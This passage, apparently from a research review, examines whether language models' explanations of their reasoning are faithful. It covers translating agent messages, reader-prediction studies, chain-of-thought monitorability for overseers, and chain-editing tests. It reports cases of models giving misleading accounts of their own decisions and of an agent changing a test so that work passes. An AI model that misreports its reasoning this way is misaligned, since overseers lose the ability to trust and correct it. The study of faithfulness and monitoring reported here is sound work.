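2. For each one, draw a *distractor*, an alternative speaker state that could occur with the same listener observation.
3. Weight each combination by p(z | s) p(z′ | s), and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
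4. Calculate the divergence between the two posteriors, counting only the true state and the distractor.
5. Add up the weighted divergences.

The translator repeats this for every phrase on a fixed list and returns the phrase with the lowest total. It needs many samples because a single distractor can be uninformative. "Many" looks like a perfect translation of "hexagon" if the distractor is the square, but not if it is the circle.

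The speaker models are small neural networks. One learns to imitate the agents' messages, and another learns which words people use in a given situation. The real agents also use their memory when they choose a message, but the imitation leaves memory out to keep the calculation simple.

### What a low score guarantees

In the shapes game, preserving beliefs can cost reward. Andreas and colleagues' first proposition limits that cost for an idealised game in which a speaker sends one message and a listener takes one action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward given its beliefs. If *q* is at most *D* for every translation, the claim is:

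reward with translation ≥ reward with a shared language − √(2D)

The proof converts divergence into a distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, δ² is at most half the divergence, so the average δ is at most √(D/2). If two beliefs differ by δ, the expected reward of any action differs by at most δ. The proof uses this reward bound twice, once to move from the original beliefs to the translated ones and once to move back. The loss is therefore at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

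When "hexagon" is translated as "many", *D* is ln 2 and the bound is √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no loss can exceed 1 and the proposition guarantees nothing in this case. The bound falls below 1 only when *D* is below 0.5 nats, and limiting the loss to 0.1 requires a *D* of 0.005, so the bound is useful for translations that are already almost perfect.

Because of its weights, *q* can also give a perfect score to a translation that misleads the listener. Suppose that speaker and listener both see a pair of colours, either red and green or navy and yellow, and the speaker has to identify one of them. Agents use a certain vector for red and for navy, while people use the word "warm" for red and for yellow. Both messages identify red in the first pair, but in the second the vector identifies navy and "warm" identifies yellow. Red is the only colour for which speakers use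 both messages, so it receives all the weight and *q* is zero, a perfect score, even though translating the vector as "warm" makes the listener choose yellow whenever the target is navy.

The proposition as stated would rule out any loss of reward here. The proof fails in such cases because one step averages over all of the listener's contexts, while *q* averages only over those in which both messages are likely. The argument holds if the listener's observation is independent of the speaker's state, as in the shapes game, where the listener sees nothing. It doesn't cover games in which both players look at the same pair of colours or birds. Andreas and colleagues present their theory as a source of intuition about idealised games and rely on experiments for the rest.

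The second proposition is about people who play the same game in different ways. Some drivers might report their position on the map, and others their position relative to the intersection. Suppose these groups use entirely different phrases, and the agents' messages have exact equivalents (*q* = 0) in one group's phrases but not in any other's. The method will then translate every agent message into a phrase from the matching group, even if few people belong to it. This follows from the definition, because the translator picks the phrase with the lowest score and no score is below zero. The conventional criterion would instead favour whatever most people say in the same situation.

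### Colours, birds and cars

The experiments used two reference games and the driving game. In a reference game, both players see two colours or two photographs of birds, and the speaker has to tell the listener which one is the target. The English phrases came from existing collections of colour names and bird descriptions. The possible translations were all individual words that appeared at least five times for colours, and the 50 most frequent two-word phrases for birds.

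Andreas and colleagues had to collect the driving data themselves. Pairs of online workers played 382 games on five small road maps. They were told that they were driving in thick fog and could talk to the other driver. Each message could have up to three words. The researchers kept 100 games for testing.

In the main test, a listener received a translated message and two possible states, and guessed which state the speaker was in. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. For messages translated from English to neuralese, the listener was the learned agent. In the other direction, it was a simulated human, a simple statistical model that scores how well a set of words fits a state, regardless of their order.

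| Game and direction | Conventional | Belief-matching | Same listener, no translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to simulated human | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Colours, human to agent | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds, agent to simulated human | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Birds, human to agent | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving, agent to simulated human | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Driving, human to agent | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

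Belief-matching did better than the conventional criterion in all six comparisons. The translations also look sensible. Typical colour words for one vector were "olive", "puke" and "pea", and the agents seemed to distinguish birds by coarse features such as size and colour. But the driving results are weak in absolute terms. The conventional criterion was worse than guessing in both directions, and an accuracy of 0.57 is not much better than guessing.

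The simulated human scored 0.86 on translated colour messages and 0.83 on messages that people had written. Andreas and colleagues infer that the agents found a better strategy than the people in the data, and that the translation preserved it. Some of the advantage may also come from the test. The translator's model of human speakers and the simulated listener both learned from human training data, so the translator may have favoured words that suit this listener.

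The simulated listener made the same judgement as real people 83% of the time for colours and 77% for birds and for driving. This reasonably supports using it to compare two methods. However, the accuracies for translated agent messages all come from the simulation, and in every game its rate of disagreement with people (17% to 23%) is larger than the improvement over the conventional criterion. It is therefore uncertain how much real readers would gain.

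For driving, the researchers also tested behaviour by replaying recorded human games with a learned agent as the other driver and giving the agent translations of the human's messages.

| Players and translation | Average reward | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, none needed | 1.93 | 0.71 |
| Human and agent, random | 1.35 | 0.64 |
| Human and agent, conventional | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| Human and agent, belief-matching | 1.54 | 0.67 |

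The drivers earned slightly more reward with belief-matching translations than with translations chosen by the conventional criterion, but they completed no more games. Even with random translations they completed 64% of games, which suggests that they could usually finish without understanding each other. The behavioural test is therefore not very sensitive to translation quality.

### The same belief or a true belief

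*Translating Neuralese* contains two versions of the belief-matching standard. The score *q* compares the belief produced by the translation with the belief produced by the original message. The experiments compare the listener's guess with the speaker's actual state, and Andreas and colleagues count a message as understood if the listener can form a correct belief about that state.

The two versions are related mathematically. One way to measure the inaccuracy of a belief β′ is −ln β′(s), where *s* is the true state; it is zero for a listener who was certain of the truth. If the speaker model is right, then over many uses of a message in the same context

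average inaccuracy with the translation = average inaccuracy with the original + KL(β ‖ β′)

The divergence is the inaccuracy that the translation adds. A perfect translation adds none, but it doesn't remove any that was already there.

Suppose agents send a certain vector to signal that the intersection is clear, but a car is there 5% of the times they send it. People use "all clear" with the same error rate. Both messages make a listener 95% confident that the intersection is clear, so the divergence is zero and the translation is perfect. When a car is there, the translation still produces the same belief as the original, but that belief is badly wrong, with an inaccuracy of −ln 0.05, or about 3 nats.

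Similarly, a flawless French translation of Report 2 would leave a French reader falsely believing, as a reader of the English would, that the model chose B because of the facts. A translator can reasonably stop there, since correcting the message is a different job. But someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer needs the belief to be true.

In the games, the difference rarely matters, because the agents earn their reward by keeping each other well informed. Language models may have no such incentive when they write about their own reasoning.

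An ideal listener is also harder to mislead than an ordinary reader. The listener's posterior depends on how the speaker actually uses a message, so if agents sent "all clear" only when a car was coming, a listener who knew this would brake. Suppose a note and the facts each decide a model's answer half the time, and the model writes text like Report 2 equally often in both cases. A listener who knows this learns nothing from the report about which one decided the answer, and stays at 50% for each. A reader who interprets the report as if an honest person had written it will be fairly sure that the facts decided. Whether Report 2 produces a false belief therefore depends on which of these listeners the standard uses.

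### What the method takes for granted

The calculation needs a prior, meaning how often each state occurs. The designer of a game knows this, and Andreas and colleagues assume access to it. For a report of reasoning, the states would be the ways a model might have reached its answer, and nobody has a list of these or knows how often each occurs.

Translating messages by the beliefs they produce also requires a speaker model, so someone has to observe many messages together with the states in which speakers sent them. Before interpreting a new report, an evaluator would have to know how the AI reached its answer in many earlier cases, which is the information the reports were supposed to provide. Planted hints supply some of this information, for one kind of influence at a time.

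The listener in the formula interprets a message by the way its speaker uses it. Andreas and colleagues accept that neither people nor agents generally calculate such posteriors explicitly, but they cite earlier work in which Bayesian models described both fairly well. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tests language models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it", known as Moore's paradox. It compares the situations in which a model would produce a sentence with those the model considers possible on hearing it. Only four combinations of model and setting were consistent in all 12 situations. In most of the others, the model accepted situations in which it would never have used the sentence as a speaker, and reasoning before answering made this more common. If the listener is a language model, its beliefs may therefore differ considerably from those in the formula.

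Finally, the translator can only choose from a fixed list of phrases. If nothing on the list comes close, it still returns the least bad phrase, and readers can't tell that the match is poor unless they also see its score. Levy and colleagues removed this restriction with a system that writes new English sentences, trained on agent messages and image captions that are not paired with each other. The translations usually captured the main object in an image but sometimes added details, such as a mouse that was not in the picture. On a measure of how well text fits an image, the best set of translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.29 for human captions and 0.15 for translations of messages from untrained agents. The researchers also trained several pairs of agents on the same game. The quality of an image's translation from one pair's messages was almost unrelated to its quality from another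 pair's. They attribute this to each pair having developed its own code, which means a dictionary for one pair may be useless for another.

### Testing a meaning in other situations

Two messages can lead to the same choice without meaning the same thing. If the only green objects in a scene are also the only squares, "the green ones" and "the squares" pick out the same objects. In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) trained a speaker network that received up to 20 objects, some of which were targets, and compressed this information into a vector of 64 numbers. A listener network used the vector to identify the targets. To distinguish messages that lead to the same choice in one scene, they gave the listener the same vector with other scenes from the data and compared its choices with those that follow from a human description of the original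 targets.

The listener's choices matched the human description for 92% of individual objects, but matched completely in only 63% of scenes. For 35% of the vectors, the match was complete in every scene tested. A simpler hypothesis, that the listener accepts only exact copies of the original targets, scored 74%, 27% and 5% on the same three measures. Human descriptions are therefore a good guide to what most vectors do, but exact equivalence is much rarer, so reporting only the 92% would make the two languages look more alike than they are.

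Andreas and Klein also found some grammar in the vectors, although the networks had not been trained on language. They collected pairs of vectors that matched opposite descriptions, such as "green" and "not green", and fitted a single linear transformation to turn one vector into the other. When they applied it to new vectors, the listener's choices matched the negated description for 97% of objects. Similar transformations for "and" and "or" reached 90% and 92%.

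Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They repeated an earlier experiment in which a sender and a receiver look at photographs of two different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and the sender picks one symbol to indicate the target. The experiment is a simple case of the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described. Observers had hoped that the symbols would come to stand for concepts.

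The researchers measured how similar each agent's representations of different images were, and correlated the results. After successful training, the sender's and receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with those in the original image features, which reflect what the photographs show. Two avocados with similar original features had dissimilar representations in the agents, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had nearly identical ones.

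Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random numbers. Agents that had trained on photographs still identified the target 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second version of the game, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two things, which should have encouraged them to use concepts. These agents scored 87% on random numbers. When the researchers swapped target and distractor in the random pairs, the sender's most likely symbol changed more than 99% of the time. The symbols seem to express a comparison between the two inputs rather than a property of either one.

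Bouchacourt and Baroni did not test belief-matching translations, but their result suggests how one could mislead. Two agents might use a symbol for an obscure numerical difference between bird photographs that usually coincides with black wings in the available photographs. "Black wings" could then get the best score on the list. A person reading the translation would usually pick the right bird, but would also falsely believe that the agents recognise wings. More photographs of the same kind would not expose the error, because the symbol and the phrase would apply differently only to other inputs. A score of zero would not rule out the error either, since the posterior in the formula is a belief about which bird the speaker saw, not about how the speaker told the birds apart.

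## Measuring what readers come to believe about the model

Researchers cannot directly observe what a person believes after reading a language model's report, or calculate it as *Translating Neuralese* did for the listener in its games. They therefore ask the reader to make predictions about the model. A reader who has learned what drove an answer should be able to say how the model would answer a slightly different question.

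In the invented case of the note that names option B, the evaluator could ask readers to predict what the model would have answered without the note. A reader of Report 1, which gives the note as the reason, will expect a different answer, and the model does switch to C. A reader of Report 2, which mentions the note but implies that the model chose B because of the facts, will expect B again and be wrong. This test doesn't require looking at the model's activations.

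### Simulatability gain

A reader may predict correctly without any help from the report, especially if the new question is almost the same as the old one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore ask for each prediction twice. The first time, the reader has the original question, the model's answer and the new question. The second time, the reader also has the model's explanation of its original answer. If A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, then

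simulatability gain = A₁ − A₀

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose a reader makes 100 predictions and gets 70 right without explanations and 79 right with them, a gain in accuracy of 0.09. The explanations removed 9 of the 30 errors, so the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A reader who went from 90 right to 93 would also have a normalised gain of 0.30, because the explanations removed 3 of 10 errors. If the first reader had instead gone from 70 right to 64, the normalised gain would be −0.20, meaning the explanations caused more errors than they removed.

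The normalised version allows a fairer comparison between easy and hard sets of questions, but it becomes unstable when the reader already predicts almost every answer correctly. At a starting accuracy of 0.95, one more correct prediction in a hundred raises the normalised score by 0.20. Both versions also measure only the net effect. Out of 100 predictions, a gain of 0.09 in accuracy could mean that the explanations corrected 9 and made none wrong, or that they corrected 20 and made 11 wrong.

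The new questions also have to be close enough to the original one for the explanation to bear on them. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1 gram. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader has to guess what the model believes a dollar bill weighs, and no explanation of the first answer could help with that.

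A gain of this kind is evidence about the reader's beliefs, but only those that affect the predictions. Someone who thinks Claude adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 will correctly predict its answers to similar sums, even though Claude does not add that way.

### Explanations of ordinary decisions

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions from seven well-known datasets of structured records. A typical question describes a patient's age, type of chest pain, cholesterol and other features, and asks whether the patient has heart disease. The researchers paired each original question with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which gave 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each dataset. The readers were five language models, several of which were also among the 18, and the researchers averaged the results across them.

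Explanations from all 18 models improved readers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of readers' errors. The gain varied even more by topic than by model, averaging 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare.

Some errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. To find out how many, the researchers sampled two of the models repeatedly and calculated the score of a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, this reader would have a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for real readers. For gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Most of the gain that the explanations failed to provide was therefore achievable.

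Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if it leads all five readers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and about 6% to 9% for the larger commercial ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. A reader who believed the explanation would have expected it to stay on course again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

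The example, which suggests a concealed preference about sex, doesn't seem to be typical. In the income-guessing task, misleading explanations were more common when the two questions differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have difficulty describing how they weigh the features that matter for the task.

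Any sensible explanation might produce this gain by telling the reader which features are relevant to heart disease, even if it revealed nothing about the model itself. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Own explanations | Another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
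| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage looks real, but explanations from a model that had no information about how the other one had decided provided roughly nine tenths of the gain. Even the remaining tenth may not require introspection. A model that generally gives great weight to cholesterol will tend to use it in its answers and mention it in its explanations, without needing to observe what happened in a particular case.

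Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar with questions about short passages. A chain of thought by Llama-3-8B raised a reader's rate of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 percentage points for predictions about Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for predictions about other models. They also showed that the gains don't depend on good prose. A fixed template that named the most influential sentence of the passage produced gains of 9.9 to 16.9 points. When a language model rewrote the same evidence as a fluent explanation, the gains fell to between 1.7 and 2.4 points.

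### Explanations of unusual behaviour

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines odd behaviour in response to real users' prompts, a less orderly test than changing one feature of a hospital record. Its pipeline samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model picks out an unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

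One prompt contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the usual meanings of "max" and "min", even though the code uses them differently.

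The researchers used these experiments to make claims of the form "this edit would change this behaviour". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. The false claims are still plausible, because the investigator thought each one worth testing. A reader sees the whole conversation, with or without the model's explanation of its behaviour, and judges whether the claim is true.

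Explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not help any of the five readers, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations from the investigations. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate. These explanations named specific edits very confidently but were often wrong, so strong readers, who could have predicted well from the conversation alone, lost accuracy by trusting the explanations.

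Another test of the same trained models shows that explanations can improve by the usual measure and still be almost uninformative. The models judged personal disputes after the user had stated an opinion, and then explained their verdicts. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost never mentioned the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict, which would be an excellent result in the hint test. But it also did so in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made little or no difference, so a reader who knew both figures would learn practically nothing from the admission about whether the opinion had mattered. The larger model did better, mentioning the opinion in 61% of the cases where it had changed the verdict and 31% of those where it had made little or no difference.

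Training the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour worked much better, and it carried over to prompts from a different source and to planted hints. But the trained models predicted their own behaviour only almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversation without any special training. A second model trained on the same data also predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did. Karvonen and colleagues therefore found no sign of privileged self-knowledge, at least in models with about 8 billion parameters.

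The researchers also let Claude Opus 4.8 question three tools that read activations, including activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. None improved its predictions. The tools' output usually included both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever the connection between them. The autoencoder descriptions explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

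### Why the two studies disagree

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the kind of task may explain the contrast with Mayne and colleagues' results. This seems right, and the kind of task could explain the contrast in at least two ways.

First, the records in the earlier study involve decisions that most competent models would make for much the same reasons. An explanation that lists those reasons will usually be close to the truth, which also fits the finding that another model's explanation does nearly as well. The pipeline, by contrast, selects behaviour that looks strange. The cause of such behaviour is probably not a sensible one, so a sensible-sounding explanation is likely to be wrong. When Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. One of its chains of thought included the claim that the show had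 been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Second, readers in the two studies started with different amounts of information. In the study of records, a reader without the explanation saw little more than a one-word verdict. In the study of conversations, the reader saw the model's full response, which is often long and may already contain most of the justification for its answer, so an explanation had less to add.

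The quality of the models is a less likely cause. Mayne and colleagues found positive gains even for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, whereas explanations from a model several hundred times larger did not help readers with its odd behaviour. The strength of the readers also cannot explain why the untrained models' explanations failed, since they failed with both weak and strong readers.

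The later study is probably the better guide for someone who relies on explanations to catch mistakes. In most ordinary decisions, the reader's first guess about the model's reasons is about right, and these cases dominate an average. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes the average case, and that nobody knows how it relates to cases in which a model has a reason to misreport.

### People as readers

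In all of these experiments the readers were language models, which are cheaper than people and can make thousands of predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared human readers with language models. They used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each reader saw the model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variant, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

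Explanations raised accuracy by about 0.31 on average for the weaker of two model readers and by about 0.15 for the stronger one, which was more accurate to begin with. The 28 human participants, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, improved from 0.614 to 0.634. That is around 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

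People who become much more confident but barely more accurate have mostly gained a false sense of understanding. A plausible but unfaithful report can be expected to have this effect, and participants' comments show how it happens. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that the model would answer that police officers are in danger, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. The comparison sounded relevant but had no bearing on the model's next answer. Participants did better when the explanation gave a criterion they could apply directly to the new question.

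The model reader was also a poor substitute for the human readers. On the items both had judged, its yes-or-no predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both had answered at random. Gains measured with model readers are therefore weak evidence of how much a person would learn from the same explanations. The simulated listener in *Translating Neuralese* came closer to matching real people, though on a different kind of judgement.

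### Guessing which sentence mattered

Predicting an answer is an indirect way to test beliefs about reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people directly which earlier sentence in a chain of thought a later one depended on. To find the right answers, they removed sentences. Let M(q, …) be the next sentence that the model writes, given the question *q* and the sentences so far. Then sentence *c* influences a later sentence *t* if

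M(q, s₁, …, s₍ₜ₋₁₎) and M(q, s₁, …, s₍ₜ₋₁₎ without s_c) differ in meaning.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split a chain of thought into sentences and choose a target sentence.
2. Remove one earlier sentence, leave the others as they are, and let the model write the target again. The model always picks its most probable next token, so chance plays no part.
3. Have another language model rate the similarity of the old and new targets from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less means that the removed sentence mattered, and 8 or more means that it did not. The researchers discard everything in between.
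4. Offer a participant four earlier sentences, only one of which mattered, and show how the target would begin without it.

The chains came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had solved 15 arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each, with a bonus for high scores. They were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant reached 48%. Accuracy did not vary significantly with a background in science or engineering, experience with AI, or time spent on a question. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct only about 40% of the time. People evidently read these texts in a similar way, which often leads them to the wrong sentence.

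One question is about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," depends on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead suggests what to find first. Most readers would look for an earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints. One of the options does, but the model still writes the target without it.

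This example makes the result easier to understand and less alarming. The problem itself gives the length of a sprint, so the model can still find it after losing the sentence that repeats it. If two sentences contain the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so by this definition neither has any influence. The remark about going step by step affects what the model writes next, even though it supplies no fact that the solution needs. A participant who picked the sentence about the sprints may have understood how 60 metres entered the calculation but misjudged the effect of removing that sentence.

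The test therefore shows that people are bad at predicting how one kind of edit will affect the next sentence. It doesn't show that they misunderstand how the model reached its final answer, because the researchers didn't ask whether the answer would change. The problems were also so easy that the models may not have needed most of their written steps. People might do better on harder problems, where later steps use earlier results. Other ways of editing a chain of thought, which the next section covers, could also give different results about which steps depend on which.

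Participants scored 37.8% on chains by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9%, which is below chance, on chains by Qwen3-32B. This difference is a further reason for caution, because there were only about 25 questions for each model and everyone saw the same ones, so a few unusual questions could have changed the scores considerably. Still, the results don't support the common assumption that anyone who can read a chain of thought can also see how the model uses it.

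### Monitorability

An overseer often has a narrower purpose than understanding a model's reasoning. A company that lets an AI agent work on its software may only want to know whether the agent is about to do damage. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) defines *monitorability*, following *Monitoring Monitorability*, as how well an overseer can detect specific properties of what a model does, for instance whether an action will cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, uses the word in much the same way. Its *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence.

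Monitorability differs from faithfulness because a text can be incomplete or partly false and still reveal what the overseer needs. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails a test, and it writes that it will change the test instead because the test is out of date. Even if that isn't its real reason, the overseer has learned about the change and can stop it. In the note example, Report 4's claim that the note had no influence is plainly false. But an overseer who didn't know about the note will learn of it from the report and can ask the question again without it.

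Conversely, an agent might give a complete and true account of how it wrote a piece of code, but in terms that only a specialist could follow. If the code has a dangerous flaw and the overseer isn't a specialist, the account may be faithful without making the flaw any easier to find.

This is why Korbak and colleagues could recommend monitoring chains of thought while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. A monitor that catches many problems is useful even if the text it reads doesn't reliably explain the model's behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* provides some support for this view. In practical settings, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions, and the leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer chains usually made monitoring easier. So did asking the agent follow-up questions and giving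 the monitor what it wrote while answering them.

The same work also shows that monitorability depends partly on the monitor. A weak model watching a strong agent noticed more when it had more computing time, even though the agent and its text stayed the same. The improvement was steeper when the weak model could read the agent's chain of thought.

It is uncertain whether these texts will stay as informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report on the institute's tests of leading models before release. They have tracked the properties that make monitoring possible since May 2026, and in December they found that many of these were weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI also expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, partly because of how developers train them, which a later section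 discusses. A score could fall without reports becoming less faithful, because a model that can do more without writing anything down may report truthfully on the little it does write and still leave the overseer with less to go on.

### When the verdict depends on the reader

If a small model predicts better after reading an explanation and a large one predicts worse, as happened with the trained models of Karvonen and colleagues, then under belief-matching the same text is faithful for one reader and unfaithful for the other. This is awkward for anyone who thinks of faithfulness as a relation between a report and the model that wrote it, because a report could become unfaithful when someone releases a better reader, even if neither the report nor the model has changed.

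Content-matching does not appear to have this problem, because the cause of the answer in the case of the note is the same whoever reads about it. Prediction tests do avoid the problem that led Jacovi and Goldberg to exclude human judgement, because readers predict the model's behaviour rather than rate how convincing the explanation sounds, and their predictions can be checked against what the model does. This makes the test more objective, but the result still depends on who took it.

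One reply is to fix the class of readers in advance. "Faithful" is then short for "faithful for English-speaking adults without technical training", or for a particular monitoring model with a given amount of computing time, and the verdict is as definite as any other measurement. We judge medicine labels in the same way, by whether patients who read them take the right dose, and labels can still be accurate even though this test depends on the reader.

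The reply works, but researchers do not always accept its consequences. The class has to consist of the people or models that will actually use the report, and 60% agreement between a model reader and human participants is too low for one to stand in for the other. A positive average over several readers can also hide the most important effect, since it might combine large gains for weak readers with losses for strong ones. Researchers also have to hold the questions fixed, as well as the readers. In the experiment with 28 participants, the effect of explanations ranged from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.06, depending on how the researchers had varied the question.

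Results of this kind also go out of date. If a company replaces its monitor with a stronger model, it has to run the test again, even if the agent and what it writes haven't changed.

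## Changing something and checking whether model and report agree

A prediction test compares what a reader expects with what the model does after a change. An intervention test makes a similar comparison without measuring a reader's beliefs. The evaluator works out which effect the report implies, makes the change and looks at the result. If eᵢ is the effect the report implies for change *i*, and oᵢ is the effect that occurs, then over *n* changes

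agreement = (number of changes for which eᵢ = oᵢ) / n

Removing the note that names option B changes the model's answer to C. Report 1 gives the note as the reason for the answer, which implies such a change, so it agrees with the result. Report 4 denies the note's influence, so it disagrees. Report 2 is harder to score because it doesn't literally claim anything about the note's effect, and the evaluator has to decide whether to count what a reader would naturally infer.

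A bad report can also score well. Suppose an evaluator removes ten sentences from a prompt, one at a time, and only one of them affects the model's answer. A report that denies every influence would match the results nine times out of ten. The test therefore has to include enough changes that should affect the answer, as well as enough that should not.

An evaluator can change the input, the written steps of a chain of thought, or an activation. Removing the note from the input shows whether it affects the answer, but not how. Editing the written steps shows whether the answer depends on them. Changing an activation can show what a particular internal state contributes, but requires access to the network.

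### Cutting and corrupting the chain

The two best-known edits to a chain of thought come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the truncation test they kept only the first few sentences of a chain and asked for the answer. In the inserted-error test they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model continue from there, and then asked for the answer.

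In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. In the original chain, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model continued to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the text.

The last two columns below give roughly the average share of edits that changed the answer.

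| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Truncation | Inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
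| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The researchers also replaced whole chains with dots, which did not improve accuracy over having no chain. Paraphrasing the chains made little difference. The benefit of the chains therefore didn't seem to come from extra computing time alone or from information encoded in their exact wording.

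These chains were about four sentences long. Current reasoning models write far more and often correct themselves, which changes what the inserted-error test can show. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models on problems that all nine had solved. They cut each model's own chain at one of five points, edited it in one of seven ways, and let the model continue eight times. The edits included random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a wrong step and an invented mathematical fact. In most conditions, the models nearly always still reached the correct answer.

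Irrelevant and misleading insertions lengthened these models' chains by more than 200% in some settings, and the models often wrote something like "wait" or "let me check" before they recovered. They had evidently processed the inserted text and rejected it. An unchanged answer can therefore follow a large response to the edit, even though the logic of the 2023 test would treat it as a sign that the model ignored its chain.

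Paraphrasing reduced accuracy here, though it had been harmless in 2023. Von Recum and colleagues link this to the loss of expressions of doubt, which help the models notice errors. So if a model fails after someone rewords its chain, as with Report 3, a private code is only one possible explanation.

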